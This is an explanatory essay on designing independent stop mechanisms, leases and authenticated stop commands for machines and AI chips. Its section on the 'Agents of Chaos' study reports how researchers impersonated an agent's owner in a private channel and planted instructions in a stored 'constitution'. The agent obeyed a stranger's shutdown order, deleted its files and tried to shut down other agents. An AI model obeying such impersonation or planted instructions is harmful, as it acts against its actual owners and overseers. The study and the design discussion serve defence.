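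In 2015 DARPA gave a red team, a group of friendly attackers, six weeks to take control of the helicopter. The team started with control of a section of the mission computer that ran camera software. They could crash that section but could not break out of it or disturb the flight controls. In 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, while rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer, and the safety pilot never had to touch the controls.

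This is strong evidence, since the attackers began inside the machine, as a faulty self-modification would. The red team could not affect flight control, and the same separation would protect a stop. But the proofs assume that the hardware behaves as they describe and that the engineer who sets up the system hands out the right capabilities. If the survey boat's navigation software receives permission to write to the stop's memory, the kernel will allow it to. The proof also covers only a particular version of the kernel, so the main software must not be able to replace that version.

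The stop also needs guaranteed processor time, which memory protection does not provide. In the earlier example, a slow obstacle detector could delay a stop command by three seconds. Suppose the kernel reserves 30 milliseconds of every 100 for the stop, enough to process one command. In the worst case, the command arrives just as an unused reserved slot ends, waits 70 milliseconds for the next one and takes 30 to process, so the delay is at most 100 milliseconds, however slow the detector becomes. This limit is slightly longer than the unprotected design's 90 milliseconds with a fast detector, and the detector can never use more than 70% of the processor.

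With logical separation, the stop program still shares a power supply and processor with the software it stops. If the computer loses power, the stop program also stops running, and the boat is safe only if the relay opens by itself when nothing holds it closed. Separation also matters in much simpler systems. Summer Yue's messages failed to halt OpenClaw because they went through the agent's own message handling. Killing its processes worked because the operating system ended them without relying on the agent.

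### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

Stopping the main software is not enough if the machine still has to be steered. Run-time assurance therefore pairs a complex controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple, fully verified one. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switch hands control to the simple controller when the complex one is about to put the machine in an unsafe state. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up.

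The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose the survey boat's simple controller can only apply reverse thrust. If the boat moves at speed v, the switch takes τ seconds, reverse thrust slows the boat at a rate a, and the position may be wrong by up to s metres, the monitor must switch when the distance to an obstacle falls to

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + s.

At 4 metres per second, with a one-second delay, a deceleration of 0.4 metres per second squared and a position error of 6 metres, d = 4 + 20 + 6 = 30 metres. At 6 metres per second, d is 57 metres. If an engineer fixed the limit at 30 metres because the old software never exceeded 4 metres per second, a patch that raised the speed could defeat the stop. The monitor therefore has to measure speed independently and recalculate the limit when the speed changes.

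This design suits software that changes often because engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller once, and the complex controller can then change every night. A remote stop command can operate the same switch. The guarantee covers only the hazards that engineers designed the monitor to detect, and it holds only while the machine behaves as the calculation assumes. If a heavier sonar halves the boat's deceleration, the safe distance at 4 metres per second grows from 30 metres to 50, even if the software stays the same.

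A monitor that assumes the worst about wind, delay and position will also make false stops, taking over when the complex controller was handling the situation safely. The designers of the F-16 system ranked avoiding harm and interference above preventing every crash, because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them.

### Does independence leave the stop ignorant?

Critics of full separation can fairly argue that it gives the most drastic decision to the part that has the least information. A sealed box with a battery and a relay cannot detect whether the boat is in open water or thirty metres from rocks, so it may cut the motor when that is most dangerous. The main software has the charts and the weather, and could choose a far better safe state.

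But independence only forbids the stop from relying on the main software. It can still have a satellite receiver and a depth sounder of its own, as an autonomous termination system has its own tracking. It can even use the main software's reports, provided they can only add reasons to stop. Let C mean that a genuine stop command has arrived, I that an independent sensor has detected a hazard, and R that the main software has reported one. If the rule is

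stop if C or I or R,

then no value of R can prevent a stop that C or I calls for. Bad software can cause false stops but not missed ones. If the rule were "stop if C, unless the main software reports that stopping is unsafe", one faulty report would be enough to disable the stop.

Choosing the safe state is harder, because the best choice may depend on information that only the main software has. One compromise is a time limit. After a stop command, the box could give the navigation software 20 seconds to steer clear of the rocks and drop anchor, then cut the motor even if the boat isn't anchored. The box guarantees that the motor stops within 20 seconds, but stopping the boat safely still depends on the navigation software. Faulty software could also do damage during those 20 seconds, so the limit has to be short enough to protect the swimmers but long enough to anchor the boat.

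None of this gives the stop as much information as the system it controls has. A stop that could interpret everything the main software does would be about as complex and need patches just as often. For most machines, relying on a few independent measurements is better. Even processing those takes some code, which someone will eventually want to update.

### Triton and the safety system that could be rewritten

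Industrial plants have long separated the controllers that run a process from the ones that shut it down. A safety controller has its own sensors and outputs, and closes valves or cuts power if pressure or temperature goes too high. In 2017 attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and targeted its Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers with malware that investigators named Triton.

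Each Triconex controller has three processors that vote on every output, so the other two can outvote a faulty one. The plant's engineers changed the safety logic from a workstation on the network. The attackers took over that workstation and used the controllers' programming protocol to put their code into the controllers' memory. Voting did not prevent this, because all three processors accept new programs by the same route.

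The controllers had a physical safeguard, a key switch that had to be in the "program" position before they would accept new logic, but someone had left it in that position. Once installed, the attackers' code could take further instructions even with the key turned back to "run". In August 2017 a consistency check between the processors failed, and the controllers shut down part of the plant. That false stop led investigators to the malware. If the attackers had made no mistake, they could have secretly kept the ability to turn off the plant's protection, and the next dangerous rise in pressure might have produced a missed stop.

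Before the attack, an engineer checking the plant for independence would have found separate sensors, processors and outputs. The weakness was in who could rewrite the stop, and checking that means looking for indirect routes as well as direct ones. Suppose the survey boat's navigation software cannot write to the sealed box but can write to a shared disk, and a maintenance program installs update files from that disk on the box. Each permission looks harmless, but together they let the navigation software rewrite the stop. An engineer can find such routes by drawing an arrow from each component to everything it can modify. If any chain of arrows leads from the main software to the stop, the stop is independent only as long as nothing uses that chain.

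The surest remedy is to make it physically impossible for software to rewrite the stop's program. The program can sit in read-only memory, or in memory with a switch that disconnects its write circuit and an alarm that sounds if someone leaves writing enabled. A key switch that works only if software checks it is weaker because code already inside the controller can ignore it, as Triton showed. With a physical lock, someone must visit the machine to fix a fault in the stop's program, which is tolerable for one survey boat but expensive for a fleet of ten thousand.

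## Permission to run that expires unless renewed

A sealed box with its own battery, relay and locked program cannot cut the survey boat's motor if the stop command never reaches it. Headlands block radio signals, and faulty navigation software may steer the boat out of range. One remedy is to have the shore station repeatedly send permission to run and have the box cut the motor when the latest permission expires. An operator can then stop the boat by not renewing the permission.

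A train's dead-man's switch applies the brakes when the driver lets go of a handle or pedal. Over a radio link, the equivalent is a lease, which is permission to run that expires unless someone renews it. The term comes from computer networks. In Gray and Cheriton's *Leases* (1989), a computer holding a copy of a shared file gets a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which nobody else can change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes or drops off the network, the file server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change.

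A lease changes what happens when a software update damages the command path. Suppose the box checks renewals against the key file that the chart download deleted in the earlier example. It would reject every renewal, and the motor would stop when the lease ran out. The damage would then cause a false stop, which someone would notice, instead of a missed stop that could stay hidden for months. A lease does not help if the update can reach the timer or the relay, so the box still has to be independent.

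### The two generals problem

An operator who sends a stop command and hears nothing back cannot tell whether the boat has stopped. The command may have been lost and the boat may still be under way, or the boat may have stopped and its reply may have been lost.

More replies do not solve this, as the two generals problem shows. Two divisions of an army camp on hilltops above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture, and neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. Halpern and Moses prove in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that the generals can never attack, even if every message gets through.

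The survey boat can run into the same problem. Suppose it is close to rocks, so it should cut its motor only if a launch is coming to tow it. The launch should set out only if the boat is going to cut its motor, because the crew cannot take a moving boat in tow. Either both must act or neither should, but the radio link may lose any message.

Suppose some exchange of messages guarantees this, and take the shortest one that does. It must contain at least one message, or the launch would never learn of the plan. Whoever sends the last message acts without knowing whether it arrived. Since both must act if either does, the receiver has to act even if that message never arrives. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and an exchange without it would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this exchange was the shortest.

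The proof rules out only an exchange that always leaves both ends certain. In open water the boat can stop as soon as it receives the command, whatever the operator on shore knows, and the operator knows it has stopped once a single acknowledgement gets through. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* states the result in terms of common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The delivery of a message over an unreliable link can never become common knowledge.

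A lease avoids the problem by using a clock and an agreement, made in harbour, that the motor stops if no renewal arrives in time. The generals have no such plan at the start. If the shore sends its last renewal at noon and the lease lasts a minute, the launch crew can set out shortly after 12:01 knowing that the motor is off, although nobody has heard from the boat. A stopped motor doesn't necessarily mean that a launch is coming, because the motor also stops when the link fails.

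Waiting for a lease to expire can also take too long. At 4 metres per second the boat covers 240 metres in a minute, so it could reach swimmers 50 metres ahead before the lease runs out. The operator should therefore also send a stop command, which stops the boat at once if the link works. If the link is down, the lease still limits how long the boat can keep going.

### How often the boat stops for nothing

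Suppose the shore renews the lease every 10 seconds, the link loses each renewal with probability 0.05, and the lease expires after six losses in a row. If the boat runs all year, the shore sends about 3.15 million renewals. With independent losses, the expected number of false stops a year is roughly

3,150,000 × 0.05⁶ ≈ 0.05,

or one every twenty years.

But real links tend to lose messages in bursts. If this link also fails for two minutes once a week, twelve renewals in a row go missing each time, and the boat makes about 52 false stops a year, a thousand times as many as it would without these outages. The outages raise the average share of missing renewals only from 5% to about 5.02%, so an engineer who measured only that share would still expect one false stop every twenty years.

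Outages can also affect a whole fleet at once. In August 2025, a global failure of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen unmanned US Navy boats bobbing off California and halted operations for almost an hour, according to a Reuters report carried by Marine Link (2026). If each renewal independently had a 5% chance of being lost, the chance of one boat losing 360 in a row, an hour's worth, would be about one in 10⁴⁶⁸.

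A three-minute lease would outlast the weekly outage, but the boat could then travel 720 metres with nobody in charge. It would be better for the box to limit the boat to 0.8 metres per second after 30 seconds of silence, and cut the motor after three minutes. Ignoring the time it takes to slow down, the boat would cover 120 metres at full speed and another 120 at low speed, which is no further than under the one-minute lease. A two-minute outage would no longer stop it, though ordinary random losses would slow it about once a day. A second link by a different route would also help, provided the two don't rely on the same satellites or power supply.

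### What a lease takes for granted

The box needs a clock that the main software cannot change. If it took the time from the navigation computer, a patch that set that computer's clock back an hour would extend the lease by an hour. Gray and Cheriton point out that a slow clock is dangerous because the holder keeps using a lease that has already expired, whereas a fast clock only makes the holder give it up early. If the box's clock may run up to 1% slow, a 60-second lease can last 60 / 0.99 ≈ 60.6 seconds, and operators on shore have to wait that long before they can count on the motor being off.

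If a renewal sat in a satellite network's queue for five minutes and the box started counting when it arrived, the boat would get an extra minute long after renewals from shore had stopped. The box can prevent this by requesting each renewal and counting from the moment it sent the request.

The boat's software must also be unable to forge renewals or store them up. Signing the renewals prevents forgery as long as the key stays ashore, where the software can't reach it. To prevent storage, the box puts a fresh nonce in each request and accepts only a renewal that contains it. But if the software's second navigator runs on the server ashore that signs renewals, the software might be able to keep renewing its own permission. Even without such interference, a script that signs renewals while the operator sleeps shows only that the script is running, and it will extend the lease indefinitely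 unless someone is watching.

Finally, the machine needs a safe state it can reach without help, since it may be out of contact when the lease expires. That is harder for a drone than for the survey boat. Many drones respond to a lost link by flying back to where they took off or by landing. Both fallbacks need motors, positioning and flight software, so a bad patch can break them as easily as it can break the drone's response to a command. A timer with its own clock can still detect that messages have stopped, but it cannot fly the drone home. The battery also limits the choice, because a drone ten minutes from home has to turn back while it has at least ten minutes of charge.

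The US FAA's proposed Part 108 rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight would require operators to ensure robust communications coverage, particularly for handling lost links (Inside Unmanned Systems, *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*). The agency sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), but had not published its text at that point.

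### An off-switch inside AI chips

Halting a chip is simpler than halting a drone, because a drone halted in flight falls. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building leases into AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. The main worry is theft and smuggling. An "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet, but those chips would still halt when their lease ran out.

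The design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, on each chip. Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance starts at zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a 128-bit random number.
3. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and sends them to an authoriser, such as a regulator, probably through the chip's owner.
4. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
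5. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
6. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it authorises. At zero, it halts the part of the chip that it controls.

Each block controls something small but essential, such as addition or the routing of data between parts of the chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. Petrie's design aims to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once. An earlier sketch by CNAS (2024), a US think tank, relied on a single hardened security module to block a chip that lacked a current licence.

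The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, so Petrie estimates that a whole block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. The chance that a new nonce matches one from an earlier licence is about one in 10²⁵, even after 36 trillion licences.

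The blocks are part of the hardware, so AI software running on the chip could rewrite itself completely without altering them. But the licence limits only how much computing the chip does, so a harmful program uses up the allowance in the same way as a harmless one. Petrie suggests that later versions could tie a licence to particular model weights or approved workloads.

The allowance counts operations instead of seconds, so the chip doesn't need a trusted clock. However, a chip that sits idle with its power on keeps its allowance, and each new licence adds to the total. The authoriser therefore has to ration licences, or an owner could build up months of use in advance.

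### Stolen keys, lost keys and broken networks

Anyone who steals the authoriser's private key can sign unlimited licences and bypass the off-switch. If an attacker destroys every copy of the key, no chip that depends on it can get another licence. Petrie recommends storing keys in secure hardware, keeping encrypted backups in several places, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft does not expose every chip. Petrie also suggests requiring several keyholders to cooperate.

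Backing up a key makes its loss less likely but its theft more likely. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being stolen, keeping three copies reduces the chance of losing them all to one in a million but raises the chance that a thief gets at least one to about 3%. Encrypting the copies helps only if the thief cannot also get the means to decrypt them. No one can install a replacement public key on a finished chip, because Petrie builds the key into the wiring to prevent tampering and misconfiguration.

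To guard against network failures, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback. Longer licences delay a shutdown, because a chip with three days' allowance can keep working for three days after the authoriser decides to halt it. Each request also sends data out, which is a concern for data centres that keep their chips off the internet. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes, although 10,000 blocks with 128-bit nonces would produce 160 kilobytes.

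Petrie also proposes mixing several kinds of block on one chip in case someone breaks the cryptography. One kind uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each nonce specifies 50 of them that the licence must contain. An attacker who had recorded 100 monthly licences would know at most half the bits, and would have to guess about 25 for a new licence. With a one-second delay per attempt, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year.

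### Licensing through firmware

Petrie's off-switch is still a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without working prototypes. In an undated PL Network directory entry, one team says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware, which could check its use against policies and disable itself after a violation. This claim is self-reported and concerns a related idea, so it is weak evidence that Petrie's blocks would work.

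Ansari also criticises the layout because the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie argues that many of the features are too small for common circuit-editing tools, and that an attacker would need thousands of precise edits per chip. The alternative, one guard processor in a sealed enclosure, is easier to protect physically but, as Ansari notes, creates a single point of failure.

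Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simpler version that could arrive sooner, with licensing through firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a chip. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and permits a set number of clock cycles. In Petrie's example, 10¹⁵ cycles would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second. The chip accepts a licence only if the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before, and it stops computing when the cycles run out. Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and that existing chips could receive the system within a year.

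Firmware licensing relies on software that can be changed to enforce the lease, so the chip must refuse any firmware that its manufacturer has not signed. It must also refuse old versions, or an owner could reinstall one from before licensing began. A counter that can only go up records the oldest version the chip will accept. If the manufacturer releases a version with a flaw, owners can keep exploiting it indefinitely on chips that have not moved past that version. The survey boat's lease would have the same weakness if the box accepted software updates.

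The regulator can sign these licences in advance, so owners could also stockpile them for a time when it stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that chips prove they have used their old licences before they get new ones. Stockpiling is harder in the 2025 design because each licence is valid only for the nonce that a block has just generated. The firmware design can work similarly if a chip requests a new licence every time it starts.

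Commercial licensing of this general kind exists. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock certain chip functions. Intel's scheme is a limited precedent, because few of those customers would take a chip to a laboratory to bypass the lock and avoid paying. The paper leaves open how much work each licence should permit and how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips.

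The idea has spread to plans for governing AI agents and for international treaties. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes giving the hardware that runs an agent a signed licence with a computing budget and an expiry date. The device would count each use offline and halt when the budget ran out or the licence expired. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements and found kill switches in four and firmware licensing in three. For chips in monitored buildings, their own last resort is to cut power to the whole facility, which needs no cryptography but works only if inspectors know where the chips are.

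### Anyone who blocks renewals can stop the machine

The main objection to leases is that anyone who can block the renewals can stop the system. An attacker could halt the survey boat without a key or access to its software, using only a transmitter strong enough to drown out the renewals for a minute. Under a lease, jamming can stop a healthy boat at any time, whereas jamming an ordinary stop command matters only when someone is trying to stop the boat. An attack on the shore station could halt every boat that depends on it.

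A longer lease makes jamming harder, but it delays a stop that relies on expiry by the same amount. If the lease lasts L seconds, an attacker has to block renewals for about L seconds to cause a false stop, and an operator whose stop command cannot get through has to wait about L seconds for the system to stop. Extra channels make jamming harder without delaying the stop, because the attacker has to block all of them while the operator can still stop renewing on all of them at once. The lease can also vary with the danger, lasting 20 seconds in a crowded harbour and ten minutes in open sea, provided that the navigation software does not choose the setting.

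For AI chips, the objection is also political. Ansari warns that whoever can disable chips remotely gains leverage over other countries, and that many states would find this unacceptable. Splitting the authority among several governments would weaken any one government's leverage, but Ansari found no detailed design for doing so. Splitting it could also make false stops more likely, because the chips would keep running only if several governments agreed.

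Nvidia, which has a commercial interest because it sells the chips, rejects such controls outright. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on the company's blog, Reber writes that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He points out that the chips are also in medical scanners, air-traffic radar tracking systems and self-driving cars. The argument is strongest for machines like these, because a false stop could injure someone. It is weaker for a data centre that trains AI models, because engineers there can save a model's weights every hour. If a licence expired, they would lose at most an hour's work plus the time the chips stood idle.

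## Checking that a stop command is genuine

The sealed box must verify that both lease renewals and stop commands are genuine. If the check is too loose, a stranger can halt the survey boat in a shipping lane or restart it while a diver is clearing the propeller. If the check is too strict, or relies on stored data that an update has changed, the box rejects the operator's own commands.

### Four questions about a command

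To authenticate a command, a system must check who sent it, whether anyone altered it in transit, whether it is new or a recording of an earlier one, and whether the sender is entitled to give it.

A valid signature settles the first two, and a counter, a time stamp or a nonce settles the third. To settle the last question, the boat needs a list of which keys may give which orders. A maintenance contractor may have a key that the boat recognises, but only for reading the engine log. (Whether the operator has a legal right to order the stop is a separate matter that cryptography cannot check.)

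A signature shows which key signed a command, but not who issued it. In August 2026 a security researcher disclosed a flaw in AIT-GUI, a NASA tool for sending commands to spacecraft. According to TechRadar's *NASA's ground control software has a worrying security flaw* (2026), the tool's command interface had no authentication, so an outsider could have issued commands through it. If a console like that signs everything it sends, an outsider's command will reach the spacecraft with a valid signature.

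### Two railway brakes without authentication

Polish railways use an emergency radio signal, the radio stop, to halt trains remotely. On 25 and 26 August 2023, somebody used it to stop more than 20 passenger and freight trains. According to the Wired article quoted in Super Punch's *The “cyberattack” on Poland's railway* (2023), the radio system neither encrypts nor authenticates these commands. A receiver on the train therefore cannot be used to settle any of the four questions.

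Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed over the weekend. On the Sunday, police in Białystok arrested two men, one of them a serving police officer. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reported that they were accused of sending the signal three times that morning. On the Tuesday, after the arrests, unauthorised signals stopped another 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023). Wired described the incidents as apparent sabotage in support of Russia, while a Polish cybersecurity website thought a prank more likely, but the signal would have stopped trains whatever the sender's motive.

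American freight trains carry a device on the last car that reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes on command. In July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that this radio link relies on a checksum, a number the sender calculates from the message using a public formula (warning later revised as *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, 2025).

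A checksum detects accidental errors but not forgeries. In a simple version, the check digit is the last digit of the sum of the order's digits, so order 417 is sent as 4172. If static turns the 1 into a 7, the digits of the order add up to 18, the check digit should be 8, and the receiver discards the message. But anyone can work out that a forged order 418 needs the check digit 3. A message authentication code prevents this kind of forgery because computing it also requires a secret key.

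CISA warns that a forger could stop a train suddenly or induce brake failure, so weak authentication can lead to missed stops as well as false ones. The agency knew of no attack on the link when it last revised the warning in September 2025. Several manufacturers build equipment to the same protocol, so none of them can repair it alone. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says no software fix is planned. The railways' trade association is pursuing new equipment and protocols instead.

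### From tones to encrypted destruct commands

US rocket ranges once protected the destruct command mainly with powerful transmitters and secret codes. The Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002) describes the older systems, in which ground transmitters sent a set combination of audio tones over FM radio. An FM receiver locks on to the strongest signal, so ranges transmitted with kilowatts of power to drown out other signals. For launches that needed more security, the National Security Agency (NSA) assigned a secret sequence of tones. Tow's NASA slides, *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (2011), call this "secure but not encrypted".

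A secret sequence stays secret only until it is first transmitted, because anyone listening can pick it up. Launch ranges therefore never broadcast the real codes before launch and tested the system with different ones. The NSA judged this adequate for the near future if everyone followed the operating rules, but found the rules too cumbersome for practical use. It recommended a system that depended more on cryptography and less on procedure.

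By then, false stops had already been expensive. Tow lists the inadvertent termination of a Global Hawk, a large unmanned aircraft, in March 1999 and of a Strategic Target System rocket in November 2001. *The Design and Development of the Prototype Enhanced Flight Termination System* (Vetter and Cribbet, 2003) puts the losses from problems with the tone-based system at millions of dollars' worth of equipment. Neither source attributes these losses to an attacker. Authentication also guards against mistakes, such as a command that reaches the wrong vehicle.

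The ranges chose Triple-DES, which runs an older cipher, DES, three times with a secret key that the ground and the vehicle share. The study proposed a message with these fields, besides others for synchronisation and error correction:

| Field | Bits |
|---|---|
| Check channel, which shows that the link is working | 1 |
| Range | 16 |
| Transmitter | 4 |
| Vehicle | 20 |
| Counter | 12 |
| Command | 6 |
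| Left to the user | 5 |

The command's fields add up to 64 bits, the size of one Triple-DES block. Someone without the key can only send random blocks, which the receiver decrypts to gibberish. The range, transmitter and vehicle fields take up 40 bits, so the chance that a random block decrypts to the right values for all three is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

The counter protects against recordings, but its 12 bits allow only 4,096 values. If the ground advanced it with every message and sent ten messages a second, it would return to its starting value in under seven minutes, and old recordings could become valid again. If the counter advances only when someone gives a new command, 4,096 values are more than enough for a flight.

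By March 2011 Tow had reported about 80 operations, half of them flights, without a failure. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since 80 successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 3.7%, and the ranges allow at most 0.1%.

### One stop message, field by field

The survey boat's operator presses "stop", and the console sends a message with six fields. The sealed box checks each one.

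| Field | Example | What the box checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Console 2 | This console's key is on the list and may order a stop |
| Recipient | Boat 7 | The order is for this boat |
| Order | Stop, then anchor | The order is one that the box can carry out |
| Counter | 4,118 | The number is higher than the last one accepted, 4,117 |
| Time stamp | 14:03:20 | The time is within 30 seconds of the box's own clock |
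| Signature | 64 bytes | The signature matches all five fields above |

Without the recipient field, an attacker could record a stop command meant for boat 6 and replay it to boat 7, which accepts commands from the same console. The signature has to cover every field, or an attacker could attach a new counter value to an old command.

The boat needs both the counter and the time stamp because each can catch a replay that the other misses. Suppose the operator sends "resume" at two o'clock, and an attacker jams the boat's receiver while recording the message. At three o'clock, when a diver is in the water, the attacker plays the recording. If the boat has accepted no other order since two o'clock, the counter value is still unused, and only the time stamp shows that the message is old. If instead the boat had received the original order and the attacker had repeated it ten seconds later, the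 time stamp would pass, but the counter value would already have been used.

Now suppose the boat keeps all this data where its software can change it, and the software installs an update.

If the update restores factory settings and resets the counter to zero, every order ever recorded passes the counter check, and only the time stamp protects the boat. If the update instead sets the stored value to the largest possible number, no later order can exceed it, and the box rejects every stop. Reinstalling the console's software on shore can also block stops, because if the console's counter restarts at 1, the box will reject the next 4,117 orders.

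If the update changes the boat's clock, for example by misreading a time zone and setting it an hour slow, the boat rejects every genuine stop command because it appears to come from an hour in the future. The "resume" order that the attacker recorded an hour ago now appears current, so the boat also accepts that, putting the diver in danger.

If the update **replaces the stored key**, perhaps because a patch includes the manufacturer's test key by mistake, the operator's orders fail and anyone with the test key can command the boat. The chart download described earlier only deleted the key, so nobody could command the boat.

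Keeping the counter, the clock and the key list in the sealed box solves this, because the navigation software cannot write to them there. If the box issued a nonce for each stop command, as it does for lease renewals, the clock and the counter would be unnecessary. But the boat would then have to transmit the nonce before it could be stopped, and its transmitter may have failed. A counter and a time stamp work even when the boat can only receive.

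### Flaws in the code that does the checking

In 2025 security researchers found several flaws in CryptoLib, software that protects communications between a ground station and spacecraft running NASA's core Flight System. *CVE-2025-46673* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that versions before 1.3.2 did not check that a security association (the record of which keys and rules apply to a link) was operational before using it, which might have let an attacker bypass the protection altogether. NIST's *CVE-2025-64096* (2025) reports that the routine for installing new keys did not properly limit the amount of incoming data, which could let a remote attacker corrupt the memory.

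A third flaw, in login code, went unnoticed for three years. AISLE's *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)* reports that the company's automated analyser found the flaw and a fix followed within four days. AISLE sells the analyser, so it has a reason to stress the danger. *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew* reports that an attacker could have exploited the flaw through an operator's stolen credentials, which makes the flaw less alarming than the article's headline suggests.

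Two of the three flaws were in code for installing keys and logging in, which a system without authentication would not contain. They are a reason to keep the check on the stop path small, but not to go back to the Polish arrangement. A device that accepts only three orders and a few keys needs far less code than a general library for spacecraft communications.

### An agent that took a stranger for its owner

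AI agents often have no cryptographic check and rely on whatever the chat program displays. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers probe a group of agents for two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software behind the deleted mail described earlier, and talked to people on the chat service Discord.

A researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it for sensitive information, and it refused. The researcher then changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. This failed in the same channel because Ash compared user IDs, which stay the same when a display name changes. The researcher then opened a private channel under the false name. There, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange, relied on the name and the tone of the conversation, and accepted the researcher as its owner.

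The stranger asked the agent to shut down. According to the paper's summary of the case, the agent complied, but according to a screenshot caption, it only began to prepare a shutdown. Either way, it accepted a stop order from someone with no right to give one. It also deleted its memory and configuration files and accepted a new administrator.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, so that the check works in every channel. But these agents could edit their own instructions. Persuading an agent to change the ID would have the same effect as replacing the key on the survey boat. The check belongs in the program that passes messages to the agent, provided the agent cannot edit that program either. Some agents in the study had administrator rights on their machines, so they could have edited that program too.

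Checking incoming messages does not catch instructions that the agent has already stored. In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added a "security test day" on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. Ash tried to do this when the researcher reminded it of the date. The shutdown orders came from Ash's real account, so a check of the sender would have passed them even though Ash was not entitled to stop the other agents.

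### Should a stop be easier to authenticate than a start?

The red stop button on a lathe has no password, so anyone close enough can press it. Few people would want to add a check, because any check will sometimes reject a genuine command, and a missed stop is usually worse than a false one. Requiring a key would also prevent a swimmer in the path of an autonomous survey boat from stopping it.

Securing a command can also delay it. The ranges' 2002 study lists the time between the press of the button and the receiver's response at Cape Canaveral as 262 milliseconds for ordinary tone commands, 1,060 for secure commands to unmanned vehicles and 2,033 for secure commands to manned ones. A rocket moving at two kilometres a second travels about half a kilometre in the shortest of these times and four kilometres in the longest. The delay matters less today, and the survey boat takes only 30 milliseconds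 to read and verify a command.

However, some stops are irreversible. The Global Hawk that was stopped in 1999 could not resume its flight. An attacker can also choose when to stop a machine, for example by waiting until a train is in a tunnel, whereas a fault would halt it at a random point on the line. If strangers keep stopping a machine, its operators will be tempted to disconnect the stop mechanism.

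Rough arithmetic helps to decide individual cases. Suppose operators order g genuine stops a year and the check wrongly rejects a share r of them, while it blocks f forged stops a year. If a missed stop does harm M and a false stop does harm F, the check is worth having when

fF > grM.

If a machine receives two genuine stop commands a year, the check wrongly rejects 1% of them, and a missed stop is a hundred times as harmful as a false one, then the check reduces total harm only if it blocks more than two forgeries a year. For an aircraft that a false stop would destroy, a missed stop might be only twice as harmful as a false one, and the check would need to block only slightly more than one forgery every 25 years. These figures are invented, but the ratio between the two harms does vary this much between machines.

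If the boat runs on a lease that must be renewed by radio, an attacker can halt it by jamming the renewals, without forging a stop command. This weakens the case for a strict check on stop commands. But the attacker has to keep transmitting until the lease runs out, which makes the jammer easier to locate than a transmitter that sends one brief forged command.

One compromise is to relax the freshness check for stops alone, so that the box accepts any properly signed stop, even an old one. A wrong clock or a reset counter then can't make the box reject a genuine stop. But anyone who has recorded a single stop command can halt the boat at any time until the operator changes the key. A better compromise is to use stricter checks for commands with greater consequences. A button on the hull could let anyone, including the swimmer, make the boat idle without a key, but only for five minutes, to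 limit the effect of a prank. Cutting the power would require a signed command, and a restart would have to pass every check.

### Several keyholders

Dividing the authority among several people guards against a stolen key. Under a quorum rule, the box acts only when at least k of n keyholders have signed the order. Suppose there are three keyholders, the operator can reach each with probability 0.95, and each has a 0.01 chance of having a compromised key. If q is the chance that any one of them signs, then at least one signs with probability 1 − (1 − q)³, and at least two with probability

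3q²(1 − q) + q³.

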